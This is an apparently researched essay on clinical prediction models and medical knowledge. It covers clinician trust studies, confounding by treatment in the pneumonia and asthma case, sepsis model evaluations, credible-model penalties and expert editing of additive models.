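Reading an explanation this way is understandable but risky. The mock-up used LIME, which doesn't estimate how much the patient's risk would fall if someone changed a feature. Lack of transport might stand in for poverty, in which case free taxis would help less than the chart implies. A German cardiologist gave a more dangerous example, in which an explanation showed that the predicted risk would be lower if the patient's haemoglobin were higher. The cardiologist worried that a colleague might respond with a blood transfusion, which would be the wrong treatment.

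The Danish psychologists generally trusted their model, but hesitated when an explanation listed a demographic detail with no obvious connection to the diagnosis. One said the explanation "doesn't tell the story why the item is important". So clinicians who ask for features that fit medical knowledge seem to want, in part, features whose causal role they already understand. A model that has learned only associations can't provide that understanding.

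### Whether the model works here

Many clinicians also want evidence of performance, and some want it more. For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, most of them in intensive care or emergency medicine. Of these, 79% agreed that understanding an AI system's outputs increases their trust, but only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights.

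Darla and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that trust depends on transparency. That may be right, but the two figures come from separate questions and can't establish it. A nurse who doubts that AI is reliable may have seen no test results, and only 22 of the 57 had ever used AI in their clinical work. Neither question mentions medical knowledge, and a person can understand how a model works and still think its reasoning is medically unsound.

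In answer to a more relevant question, about what would matter when a hospital introduces such a tool, 84% of respondents rated alignment with clinical judgement as important. Slightly more gave that rating to good patient outcomes (88%) and to not disrupting their work (91%), but with only 57 respondents, these differences are too small to rank the three. All 57 rated transparency as important or very important. This result is hard to interpret because respondents were not asked how much accuracy they would give up for transparency.

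Their trust also depended on how sick the patient was. Three-quarters would trust an AI recommendation for a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% would for a critically ill patient in intensive care. Darla and colleagues interviewed an emergency physician who would trust a system only if it made logical sense and had robust data behind it.

Most clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, a study of software that reads electrocardiograms, did not particularly want to understand how an algorithm reached its conclusion, as long as high accuracy was guaranteed. Some said there is no time to study a computer's reasoning in an emergency, and one wanted to know less because clinicians already have too much to take in. Three of the eight Dutch clinicians who discussed trust said they automatically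 trust a device once it has been tested, certified and approved, just as they trust laboratory equipment without knowing exactly how it works.

This position assumes that accuracy can be guaranteed, but the Epic Sepsis Model's uneven results show why nobody can guarantee it in a new hospital. A few clinicians in the electrocardiogram study wanted explanations for this reason, to learn an algorithm's weaknesses. The comparison with laboratory equipment is also imperfect, because a laboratory can check its equipment on a sample whose true value it knows. A hospital often can't check a risk prediction until the outcome is known, and by then staff may have acted on the prediction and changed the outcome.

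Some clinicians would deal with the problem by asking for local evidence. One of the Australian doctors would trust a system sooner if someone showed that it consistently did better than the clinicians in "the type of hospital I am in", with similar electronic systems. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, which brings together earlier interview studies, found the same interest in testing a tool locally and adjusting its settings to suit local patients. It also reports that some interviewees care more about evaluation than explainability.

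Rahman and colleagues' interviews cast some doubt on this preference. Their tool predicted, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient's condition would trigger an early warning score. They showed participants the same alert with two explanations, produced by different methods, that disagreed about which factors mattered or how much. Participants were mostly untroubled by the disagreement. Six of the 14 said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and a senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously and examine the patient even if the explanation was poor. However, the researchers had chosen only cases in which the alert was correct, so the interviews can't show what would happen if a wrong alert came with a convincing explanation.

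The Australian clinicians also expected to need explanations less as they got used to a tool, and thought junior staff would need them more than senior staff. This fits what the Toronto group said about repeated success. Familiar features seem to matter most before a clinician has seen for herself that a model works well, and again whenever its output contradicts her judgment. If so, clinicians ask for familiar features partly as a substitute for evidence they don't have yet.

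### Why stated preferences are weak evidence about behaviour

All of these studies asked clinicians what they want or had them react to a demonstration. Clinicians can answer sincerely and still be wrong about what sways them. In an interview, they have time to think and no patient waiting, and they may know that the interviewer is interested in explanations. Tonekaboni and colleagues, for example, asked whether it would be helpful to see the measurements that had most influenced a prediction, and few people would probably say no to that.

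In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors each chose doses of two drugs for 16 patient cases. For some cases they saw only the patient's details. For others they also saw the doses that fellow doctors had prescribed, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion explained by a simple display of feature importance. The AI suggestions strongly influenced the doses, but adding the explanation did not increase that influence. How useful a doctor said the explanations were also did not correlate with whether they had influenced that doctor's prescriptions.

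The result means that researchers can't use a doctor's opinion of an explanation to judge how it affected her decisions. It doesn't show that explanations are worthless, because a good explanation should sometimes persuade a doctor to ignore a bad suggestion, and that would count as less influence.

*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found a similar mismatch in attitudes. The more strongly health professionals felt they needed to know which features contributed to a model's output, the less helpful they thought the output alone was for making safe decisions (correlation −0.65). Yet the researchers found no significant change in trust, satisfaction or understanding when they added an explanation to the output.

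Clinicians who ask to understand a model may not want an explanation of the model itself. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, asked 32 US clinicians, most of them nurses, to compare four ways of explaining a model that predicts death in hospital from a patient's admission notes. One used LIME to highlight influential words, and 14 participants said the highlights matched their own thinking. Another highlighted the words the model gave the most internal weight, including some like "of" and "with", and 21 participants complained that many of the highlighted words were irrelevant.

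The most popular choice, ranked first by 15 people, was a short list of written reasons for and against the prediction. A separate language model wrote them using the patient's notes and the predicted outcome, but it had no information about how the first model had reached its prediction. The reasons could therefore be medically sound but unrelated to why the first model predicted that the patient would live or die.

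## What it means for a model to agree with medical knowledge

The clinicians in Toronto wanted features that fit evidence-based practice, but a feature can fit in some respects and not others. The invented model of chest infections used diabetes, a reasonable variable, but got the direction of its effect wrong. Another model might get every direction right and still give a minor risk factor more weight than a major one. A check against medical knowledge therefore has to cover separately which variables the model uses, the direction of each effect, its shape, its weight relative to the others, and whether it changes with the patient's other characteristics.

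### From the list of variables to their interactions

The choice of variables is the easiest thing to check. Doctors expect a model that screens for iron deficiency to rely on haemoglobin and on ferritin, a protein that stores iron. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) uses this example in a scheme for scoring models that work on tables of patient data. One of its scores combines how clearly a model shows which features drove a prediction with whether clinical experts would expect those features. A model can meet the first criterion and fail the second if it shows very clearly that it relies on a feature that makes no medical sense. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues inferred the scores from each model's published design, without running the models on patient data, so a good score is only a prediction that the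 model will agree with clinical experts.

A model can look most shocking when it reverses the expected direction of a risk factor's effect. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, fitted additive models to the records of pneumonia patients at 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988. In the models, a history of chest pain lowered the odds of death by more than 30%, and chronic lung disease lowered them by 18%. Few doctors would expect lung disease to protect pneumonia patients. Lengerich and colleagues attribute the result to the more aggressive care that such patients often receive, in which case the models correctly describe the records but misstate the effect of the disease itself.

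An effect can also match medical knowledge over part of a range and then reverse. A healthy level of sodium in the blood is 135 to 145 milliequivalents per litre, and the risk of death should rise on both sides of that range. In intensive care records that a Boston hospital collected over three decades, Lengerich and colleagues found the expected rise, but above 150 the risk fell. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. Staff gave more water and electrolytes from about 150 upwards, so the patients with the highest sodium levels were probably getting the most treatment.

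Accepted medical knowledge is inconsistent about thresholds, which are part of an effect's shape. Physiology suggests that risk changes smoothly, while scores and treatment protocols change at round numbers. In the pneumonia records, the risk of death jumped when systolic blood pressure fell below 80, which Lengerich and colleagues interpret as a result of a treatment rule. A model that learned this jump would agree with the protocol but not with the physiology.

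It is harder to judge whether a model gives each risk factor the right weight, because guidelines often list risk factors without specifying how much each should count. Rachidi, Bozorgpanah and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Multiple Myeloma Prognosis with Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Data*, trained a neural network to predict whether people with myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, would die within five years. The most important feature by average SHAP value was the level of lambda free light chains, which are fragments of antibodies. Age came second and lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release, came third. Beta-2 microglobulin, a protein that doctors use to stage the disease, came only eighth. Every variable on the list is medically plausible, so a haematologist could dispute only the order.

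Finally, a feature's effect can depend on the rest of the patient. High creatinine normally means the kidneys are working badly. *Association between predialysis creatinine and mortality in acute kidney injury patients* reports on people who needed dialysis for sudden kidney failure. Within 30 days, 44.9% of those with creatinine below 4 mg/dL died, compared with 21.9% of those at or above that level. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of death were still 77% higher in the low group. One likely reason is that muscle produces creatinine, so a low level in someone with failed kidneys can be a sign of muscle wasting. A model in which high creatinine always raised the risk would match the textbook rule but be wrong for these patients. An additive model would need a pair term to predict their risk correctly.

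### Causes, risk factors and traces of care

A feature can agree with medical knowledge without causing the outcome. In the same dialysis study, the odds of death were 3.6 times as high among patients on a vasopressor, a drug that raises dangerously low blood pressure. A doctor would more likely find this unsurprising, since patients on the drug tend to be in shock, than conclude that the drug kills people.

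*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) uses a white blood cell count to explain the distinction between causes, risk factors and markers of care. In a patient with a bacterial infection, the bacteria cause the illness. A high white cell count is a risk factor, which helps doctors because it is much quicker to measure than the bacteria. The hour when staff ordered the test is a marker of care, a record of what they did, and has no effect on the patient's health.

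A model that doesn't agree with medical knowledge can still predict very well. Agniel and colleagues studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. Of those with a normal white cell count from a test at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later, compared with 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm and 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm. Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried, so the time of a test can indicate their concern even when the result is normal.

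In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) examined how much of a model's accuracy could come from such traces. They trained a neural network on 42.9 million US hospital stays using only demographic details, information available at admission and the items billed on the first day. The billing data showed which tests were done but not their results. The network predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that had the full medical records. The two models came from different hospitals, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the extra physiological data did not add much accuracy.

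Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also describe how this can mislead a doctor. A doctor who suspects a condition with a poor prognosis may order a test for it and rule it out when the result is normal. A model that has learned from test orders may still report a high risk because she ordered the test.

### A definition of a credible model

*Learning Credible Models* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2018) turns agreement with medical knowledge into a goal for training. Informally, it defines a credible model as an interpretable one that predicts no worse than other models and whose reasons for its predictions agree at least partly with well-established knowledge. The formal definition covers linear models, such as logistic regression, and has two conditions. Within any group of correlated features that help to predict the outcome, the model should spread its weight over those that experts already recognise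 and give little or none to the rest. It should also be about as accurate as models trained in other ways.

The definition centres on correlated features because, when two features always rise and fall together, the data cannot show which one should get the weight. Many training methods choose between them by adding a penalty on the weights to the model's error and minimising the total. The lasso, a standard example, penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to zero. Which feature keeps a nonzero weight can be a matter of chance, and that feature may be unknown to doctors.

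Wang and colleagues' penalty treats the two kinds of feature differently:

‖u‖₁ + √(‖u‖₁² + ‖k‖₂²)

Here u contains the weights of the unknown features, k contains the weights of the known ones, ‖u‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in u, and ‖k‖₂² is the sum of the squares in k. Suppose that one known and one unknown feature are perfectly correlated, and that predictions are best when their weights add up to 1. Every way of dividing that total between the two weights gives the same predictions, so only the penalty determines which division is chosen.

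| Weight on the known feature | Weight on the unknown feature | Lasso penalty | Wang and colleagues' penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The lasso penalty is the same for any non-negative split of the weight. The new penalty is smallest when the known feature has all the weight, so training settles on that split. However, moving the first tenth to the unknown feature barely raises the penalty. Wang and colleagues chose this property to avoid inflating the weights of known features when the others fit the data better. If experts recognise both features, the penalty is 0.71 for an even split and 1 if either has all the weight, so the two share it equally. If experts recognise neither, the penalty is 2 for any split, and the method behaves like the lasso.

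The square root keeps the preference for known features the same however large the weights are, because doubling every weight doubles the penalty. A simpler penalty, the unknown weight plus half the square of the known weight, doesn't do this. If the two weights have to add up to 1, the known feature gets all the weight. If they have to add up to 3, the penalty is lowest when the known feature gets 1 and the unknown one gets 2, because squares grow so fast.

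### What the penalty did with hospital data

Wang and colleagues first used the method to predict which patients would catch *Clostridium difficile*, a serious gut infection, during their hospital stay. Their data covered 143,602 stays at a large US hospital, about 1% of which involved the infection. The records supplied 4,739 yes-or-no variables, and the researchers worked with infectious disease experts to identify 264 of these as known risk factors. They trained the models on five years of data and tested them on the most recent year.

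They also predicted deaths in intensive care, using a public dataset of 4,000 patients with 130 features. The known risk factors were age and the 15 variables in an established severity score. To test the effect of incorrect knowledge, they repeated both experiments with the list of known features shuffled at random.

Average precision measures agreement with the list. It would be 1 if all the known features had larger weights than all the others. A random order would score about 0.06 on the infection data and 0.15 on the intensive care data.

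| Training method | Infection: average precision | Infection: AUC | Intensive care: average precision | Intensive care: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' penalty | 0.204 | 0.753 | 0.671 | 0.815 |
| Lasso | 0.032 | 0.760 | 0.131 | 0.823 |
| Known features only | 1 | 0.598 | 1 | 0.754 |
| Wang and colleagues' penalty, shuffled list | 0.031 | 0.748 | 0.589 | 0.792 |

The lasso models agreed with the experts' lists less than a random order would have, so the problem Wang and colleagues set out to fix was real. Their penalty raised agreement about sixfold on the infection data and fivefold in intensive care. But 0.204 is still far below 1, and a doctor reading that model's list of features would find many she did not recognise.

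The credible model was probably slightly less accurate than the best alternative, which scored 0.768 on the infection data. Out of 1,000 pairs of one infected and one uninfected patient, the credible model would rank about 15 fewer correctly. Wang and colleagues call the two models' accuracy comparable. Whether a hospital should agree depends on how many more infections it could prevent with the better ranking.

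Using the known features alone reduced performance much more. The AUC was 0.598, not far above chance, so most of what made infections predictable at this hospital was in variables the experts had not listed. A rule that models may use only accepted risk factors would have made predictions much worse here. The definition of a credible model avoids this by allowing unknown features whenever they improve prediction.

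On the infection data, training with a shuffled list of features had little effect. AUC hardly changed, and average precision, presumably measured against the shuffled list, was very low. On the intensive care data, the model matched a shuffled list almost as well as the real one, and AUC fell by only 0.023. Wang and colleagues suspect that so many of the features are correlated that either set can predict the outcome. If that is right, someone could train a fairly accurate model to match almost any list of features in such data, and the match would be weak evidence that the list was correct.

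Wang and colleagues also suggest that a model built on known risk factors may stay accurate longer, because accidental correlations can break over time. This is plausible, but their results don't support it. They tested the infection models on patients from a later year, and the credible model did slightly worse than the lasso.

The definition also covers only part of what clinicians ask for. Experts supply just a list of variables, and the penalty uses absolute values and squares, so it doesn't depend on a weight's sign. If diabetes were on the list, weights of −0.6 and +0.6 would receive the same penalty. The invented model with the backwards diabetes term could therefore count as credible. A developer would have to constrain the direction of the effect or correct the model by hand to rule it out.

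### Training a model towards an expert rule

A rule contains more medical knowledge than a list of variables because it also specifies how to combine them. Rachidi and colleagues used two such rules to guide their myeloma network, which they built from the records of 812 patients at Helsinki University Hospital. For each rule, training minimised the network's error plus α times its distance from the rule. They tried values of α from 0, at which the rule has no effect, to 8.

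The first rule was a logistic regression with only two features, age and LDH. The penalty grew as the network's predicted risks moved away from the regression's. Even at α = 1, age and LDH became the two most important features, and they remained so at every higher value. Accuracy did not fall, as the unguided network was right about 84 patients in the test set of 122 and the best guided network was right about 88.

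A difference of four patients is too small to show an improvement, particularly when the result is the best of several settings. The two-feature regression classified 85 patients correctly on its own, one more than the unguided network. On this evidence, a hospital might as well use the regression, which anyone can read. The rule is also based less on expert knowledge than it appears. Rachidi and colleagues tried every pair of features, kept the one that predicted best, and then noted that both features are established risk factors.

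The second rule came from the Revised International Staging System, which sorts myeloma patients into three stages. The penalty pulled each patient's predicted risk towards the average death rate for their stage. The network came to rely on LDH, albumin and beta-2 microglobulin, the blood tests that define the stages. But accuracy generally fell as α rose, and age dropped from second place to as low as twelfth.

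Age is a well-established risk factor in myeloma, so the network moved closer to one piece of accepted knowledge by moving away from another. This makes it hard to treat agreement as a single quantity. The loss of accuracy is not surprising, because Stage 2 contained 595 of the 812 patients and the penalty discouraged the network from telling them apart. Doctors use stages because stages are simple, but they don't believe that everyone in a stage has the same prospects.

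Language models can now be used to apply medical knowledge without first asking experts to write it down. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026), a language model proposes scoring rules under instructions to use round, clinically meaningful thresholds, such as a heart rate of at least 100. Under a separate instruction, a language model acts as a clinical expert and assesses whether each rule is plausible. This should produce scores that look familiar to doctors. But round numbers can hide risk, according to Lengerich and colleagues, and a model that learned medicine from text may approve a rule because it is conventional.

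### Good predictors that record care

It is hard to say whether a model that uses the hour of a blood test to predict survival agrees with medical knowledge. Agniel and colleagues compared the timing of laboratory tests with their results as predictors of three-year survival, taking each type of test separately and adjusting for age, sex and race. Either kind of information improved the prediction for 174 types of test, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them. The models were deliberately simple, and timing might add much less to a model with hundreds of variables.

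No guideline lists the hour of a test as a risk factor, but any doctor can explain why it predicts death. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, it would be an unknown feature, and a credible model could keep it as long as no known feature carried the same information. Keeping it seems reasonable if a hospital wants to estimate how many beds it will need. It is less helpful to the doctor who ordered the test at 4 am because she was already worried about the patient. The pattern could also disappear if the hospital moved its routine blood tests to 4 am.

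Agniel and colleagues argue that researchers should model this information explicitly rather than discard it, since it reflects something real about patients. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* does this in part. It identifies frequent testing of sicker patients and tests ordered on suspicion as sources of bias, and measures how much the pattern of testing contributes to its model's predictions. A doctor who knew that figure could at least tell how much of a prediction came from her colleagues' testing behaviour.

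Treatment orders cause more trouble because they look medically sensible. Antibiotics are obviously connected with sepsis, and patients who receive them are more likely to have it. Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which used antibiotic orders, would therefore pass a check of whether the variable is relevant and whether it shifts the predicted risk in the right direction. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how well the model predicted sepsis in 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

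The researchers took the model's highest score for each hospital stay, but varied how late in the stay a score could count. The AUC was 0.87 with all scores up to discharge, and 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, below chance, when they also excluded every score that came after staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that someone already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff placed such an order before the patient met the criteria.

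Part of the last fall may have occurred because records contain less information early in a stay, which would make prediction harder for any model. But in a similar test of version 2, Wong and colleagues found that the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 across the four health systems when they counted only scores from before clinicians seemed to recognise sepsis. So a sepsis model can be useful before staff act, but version 1 mostly wasn't. Its use of antibiotics as an input was medically sound but defeated the purpose of an early warning.

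Some researchers deliberately keep treatment variables in their models. *Machine learning prediction of sepsis in paralytic ileus using interpretable clinical models* concerns patients whose bowel has stopped moving, and its model includes treatments as signs of how ill a patient is, not as causes of sepsis. The model performed consistently in a second, fairly small group of patients from elsewhere. Using treatments this way is fair if everyone who reads the score understands that they are signs of severity. However, the study acknowledges that hospitals differ in how they sedate patients and manage infections, so the same treatment may not indicate the same severity everywhere.

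### When experts and guidelines disagree

All of these methods assume an agreed body of knowledge for the model to match, but sepsis has no single agreed definition. Kamran and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if they met either of two official US definitions, one for surveillance and one for measuring the quality of care. Wong and colleagues used a third, Sepsis-3, and measured an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 of the Epic model, compared with Kamran and colleagues' 0.62. The hospitals and years also differed, so it is hard to know how much of the gap comes from the definitions.

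Clinicians may not follow any official definition when deciding whom to treat. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians at three US medical centres read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that perfectly predicted onset under this definition could therefore still be hours late in the opinion of the clinicians using it.

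An official score can also conflict with what happens to patients. In APACHE II, a later version of the 1981 intensive care score, risk never falls as creatinine rises. In the most recent of the Boston records, Lengerich and colleagues found that risk peaked at about 3.5 mg/dL and then fell. Staff use of continuous dialysis rose sharply above 3 mg/dL and again above 6. The score more closely reflects the danger of failing kidneys left untreated, while the risk curve from the records more closely reflects the danger under the care patients received. A model can match only one, and the right one depends on whether the doctor is asking who needs treatment or who is likely to die despite it.

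Wang and colleagues' method can accommodate some disagreement about variables, since a feature that experts disagree on could be listed with a value of 0.5 instead of 0 or 1. But someone still has to choose the experts, and the list cannot represent a dispute about whether high creatinine should raise or lower a patient's score.

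## The pneumonia model that learned asthma lowers risk

The best-known conflict between a model and medical knowledge dates from the mid-1990s, when a large US project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. A model would estimate each patient's probability of death so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and let low-risk patients stay at home, which is cheaper and, for them, safer.

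The researchers trained several kinds of model, and neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, the networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Out of 1,000 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the networks would rank about 90 more correctly than logistic regression would. A less accurate method produced if-then rules that anyone could read. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports that this method learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

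The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they told the researchers that the rule probably reflected a true pattern. People with asthma notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner. Hospital staff then treat them as high-risk, often sending them straight to intensive care. This worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. This kind of misleading pattern, caused by giving the patients most at risk the most aggressive treatment, is called confounding by treatment.

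In their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues state as fact that pneumonia patients with asthma usually went directly to intensive care. Caruana later described this as the doctors' educated guess. The guess is very plausible, but neither account gives figures for how many of these patients went there.

The team rejected the neural networks and chose logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number. They could also have fixed the asthma problem in the networks, for example by retraining them without asthma patients, but they had no way to find out what else the networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues suggest that if pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive treatment, a network might have advised sending them home.

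The team accepted a loss of accuracy to avoid a danger it couldn't measure. The networks were ahead by only about 0.02 on the second dataset, but the gap was large on the first, and a model that ranks patients less accurately will send more of the wrong people home.

### Why held-out data could not expose the problem

The following death rates are invented, but they show how a model can pass every test and still be dangerous.

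| Patients | Die with usual care | Would die if sent home |
|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 8% | 25% |
| Without asthma | 11% | 12% |

The hospital's records contain only the first column of death rates, because every patient received the usual care. A model trained on these records correctly learns that patients with asthma have the lower risk. When the researchers test it on 1,000 asthma patients whose records they held back, it predicts 80 deaths, which is the number who died.

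Now the hospital starts using the model and sends home everyone whose predicted risk is below 10%. All the asthma patients go home, and 250 of the next 1,000 die. The model's prediction was right about patients who received intensive care, but the hospital stopped providing that care when it acted on the prediction.

The test estimates one quantity, and the admission decision needs another:

P(death | features, usual care) and P(death | features, sent home)

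More test data of the same kind would only measure the first quantity more precisely. Data from another hospital wouldn't help either if its doctors also rush asthma patients to intensive care. Caruana and colleagues' later model used records from 78 hospitals, but Lengerich and colleagues report that even these covered only inpatients, so nobody in the data had stayed at home.

Testing even counts against the correct answer. A model that gave asthma patients a risk of 25% would predict 250 deaths in the held-out group, but only 80 occurred, so the researchers would conclude the model was badly wrong. Caruana makes the same point about the real data in the lecture slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, writing that a model is "rewarded with high accuracy" for learning such patterns.

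The asthma pattern is useful for some purposes. Caruana's example is an insurance company that wants to know how much money to set aside for patients who will survive. The company won't change anyone's treatment, so it needs to predict survival under the care patients already receive, and a model that counts asthma as protective will do this better than a corrected one. Whether a feature's effect is an error therefore depends on what the hospital or company will do with the prediction.

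### What an additive model found in the same records

About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the pneumonia datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 11% of whom had died. They fitted the additive model with the age curve that jumps at 67, using 46 features. They trained it on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on the rest.

Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.843, random forests 0.846 and boosted trees 0.849. The additive model reached 0.854 with single-feature curves and 0.858 with ten pair terms added. Some of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but nothing here suggests that a readable model has to be less accurate on data of this kind. Part of the additive model's advantage over logistic regression came from letting the data shape its curves. For logistic regression, medical experts had divided age and other measurements into bands, such as ages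 64 to 68 and 69 to 72. When Caruana and colleagues made the additive model use the same bands, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

The asthma effect was plainly visible in the model, as were protective effects for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana also reports one for heart disease. The rule-based method of the 1990s had found none of these other effects. If the original team had corrected the neural networks only for asthma and then used them, it would probably have sent home patients with lung or heart disease. This is the best evidence that the team was right to worry about effects it couldn't see.

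Nobody confirmed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern. Caruana and colleagues assume they had, because the simpler methods found it. Lengerich and colleagues' more recent analysis of the pneumonia records supports this assumption. They found that a history of asthma lowered the odds of death by 20%, and that effects like this did not depend on the kind of model used.

Other odd curves reflected how the data were recorded rather than how patients were treated. When staff had not measured a patient's urea, or assumed it was normal, the dataset recorded it as 0, and the model gave these patients a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors don't usually order the test for patients who look well. Heart rate was recorded as 0 for 91% of patients, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Apparently someone had treated every rate in that range as normal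 and entered a zero.

A doctor checking this model against medical knowledge might accept both curves, since patients with normal urea and a normal heart rate should be at lower risk. But if a hospital later connected the model to a monitor that reported a heart rate of 80, the model would predict a risk even though no patient in the training data had a recorded rate near 80.

### Deleting, redrawing and forcing a curve to rise

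The simplest repair is to delete a term by setting it to zero for every patient. Caruana and colleagues centre each term so that it averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't raise or lower predictions overall. Without the asthma term, an asthma patient's score depends only on their other features.

An expert can also change the model's weight for asthma by hand. A 20% reduction in the odds of death is a weight of about −0.22 in log-odds. A doctor who thinks asthma raises the odds by half would change it to +0.41. But the doctor can't check that number against the records, because they contain no asthma patients who went without the usual care, and researchers usually can't ethically withhold care to find out. Medical knowledge supports making the weight positive, but deciding how large it should be is mostly a matter of judgement.

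The third repair is to require that risk never falls as a feature rises, which is called a monotonic constraint. One way to impose it on a finished curve is isotonic regression, which looks for the rising curve closest to the original. If fᵢ is the original score in band i, nᵢ is the number of patients in that band and gᵢ is the new score, the method minimises

Σ nᵢ (gᵢ − fᵢ)², subject to g₁ ≤ g₂ ≤ g₃ ≤ …

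Suppose the scores for four rising bands of temperature are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, with 150 patients in the second band and 50 in the third. The third score is out of order, so the method replaces both the second and third scores with their weighted average, 0.275. The other two don't change.

### What physicians did with GAM Changer

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduced GAM Changer, a program for making these repairs without writing code. It displays one curve at a time, and the user can select part of it to delete, drag, level, join with a straight line or force to rise. After each edit, the program recalculates the model's accuracy and shows how the affected patients differ from the rest. It also keeps a history, so the user can undo any change.

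A physician on the team used it to edit a model trained on the records of 26,564 children. The model predicted whether a child would receive treatment for sepsis, so its predictions reflected doctors' decisions as well as how ill the children were. The predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104°F (about 39.5 to 40°C). The team suspected that doctors had delayed sepsis treatment while waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician levelled the dip in case it made sick children look healthier than they were.

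The risk should rise as a child breathes faster than normal for their age, but the curve wobbled. The physician could have fixed this with a straight line, but that would also have removed a plateau at moderately fast rates. The plateau made medical sense because many children who breathe this fast have mild asthma or a chest infection and don't need treatment for sepsis. The physician therefore used isotonic regression, which removed the wobble but kept the plateau.

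The edit to blood pressure was based less on facts about blood pressure than on a judgement about which mistakes are worse. The model predicted lower risk when systolic pressure was very low, and the physician raised that prediction. Readings more than 20 points below normal were rare (19 of the 5,000 children loaded into the program) and were most likely measurement errors. The physician still wanted the model to treat them as high-risk, because a false alarm for sepsis does less harm than a missed case. Wang, Kale and colleagues say they might make the opposite choice for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

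The team also edited Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model. They removed the effect of asthma, calling this a conservative edit because asthma may actually raise risk. They also changed the age curve, on which people over 100 had about the same risk as people 30 years younger. The new curve gives them the same risk as people slightly younger.

The age edit shows why overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a repair is good. It affected 28 patients in a sample of 5,000 and made the model wrong about two more of them, so accuracy fell by 0.0004. A harmful edit to the same part of the curve would also have barely changed accuracy. The program also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, which the team might not have thought to check.

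The formal evaluation by Wang, Kale and colleagues has little bearing on medicine. Seven data scientists, four of them from finance, spent about an hour each with a model that predicts whether people will repay loans. All seven gave the program the top rating for being enjoyable to use. One worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Two changed a curve even though they thought it made sense, one of them to avoid penalising people with no debt. Nobody measured whether edited models lead to better decisions. The team planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor it there, which would be a much better test.

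### Setting the direction before training

Developers can also build in medical knowledge by constraining the direction of a feature's effect during training. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, did this for a model that predicts whether men treated for prostate cancer will be alive ten years later. They asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature would affect survival if everything else stayed the same. When most agreed that the effect always goes one way, the researchers discussed the feature with their main clinical collaborator. They settled on nine features for which an increase should only lower survival, including age, tumour stage and the blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA).

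They then trained boosted trees on 68,345 patients, with and without the constraints. As PSA or tumour stage increased, the unconstrained model's predicted survival rose and fell erratically, even in ranges with plenty of patients, while the constrained model's only fell. Both models had an AUC of 0.77.

Vallon and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller training sets, drawing 300 random samples of each size. The constraints improved accuracy when the model had only 100 or 200 patients to learn from, and made no clear difference with more. So in this case, making the model agree with clinicians didn't reduce its accuracy. When the two models score equally on this measure, medical knowledge is a reasonable way to choose between them, but the equal scores don't show that the clinicians were right about all nine features.

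The researchers also tested whether clinicians could recognise the constrained model from its explanations. Six clinicians each reviewed 36 patients. For each patient, they saw a SHAP chart from each model showing the five most important features, and chose the better prediction. They saw the difference between the models more easily when the two explanations differed more. The researchers had deliberately picked pairs of models that differed a lot, so clinicians would probably find it harder to spot a more typical fault from these charts.

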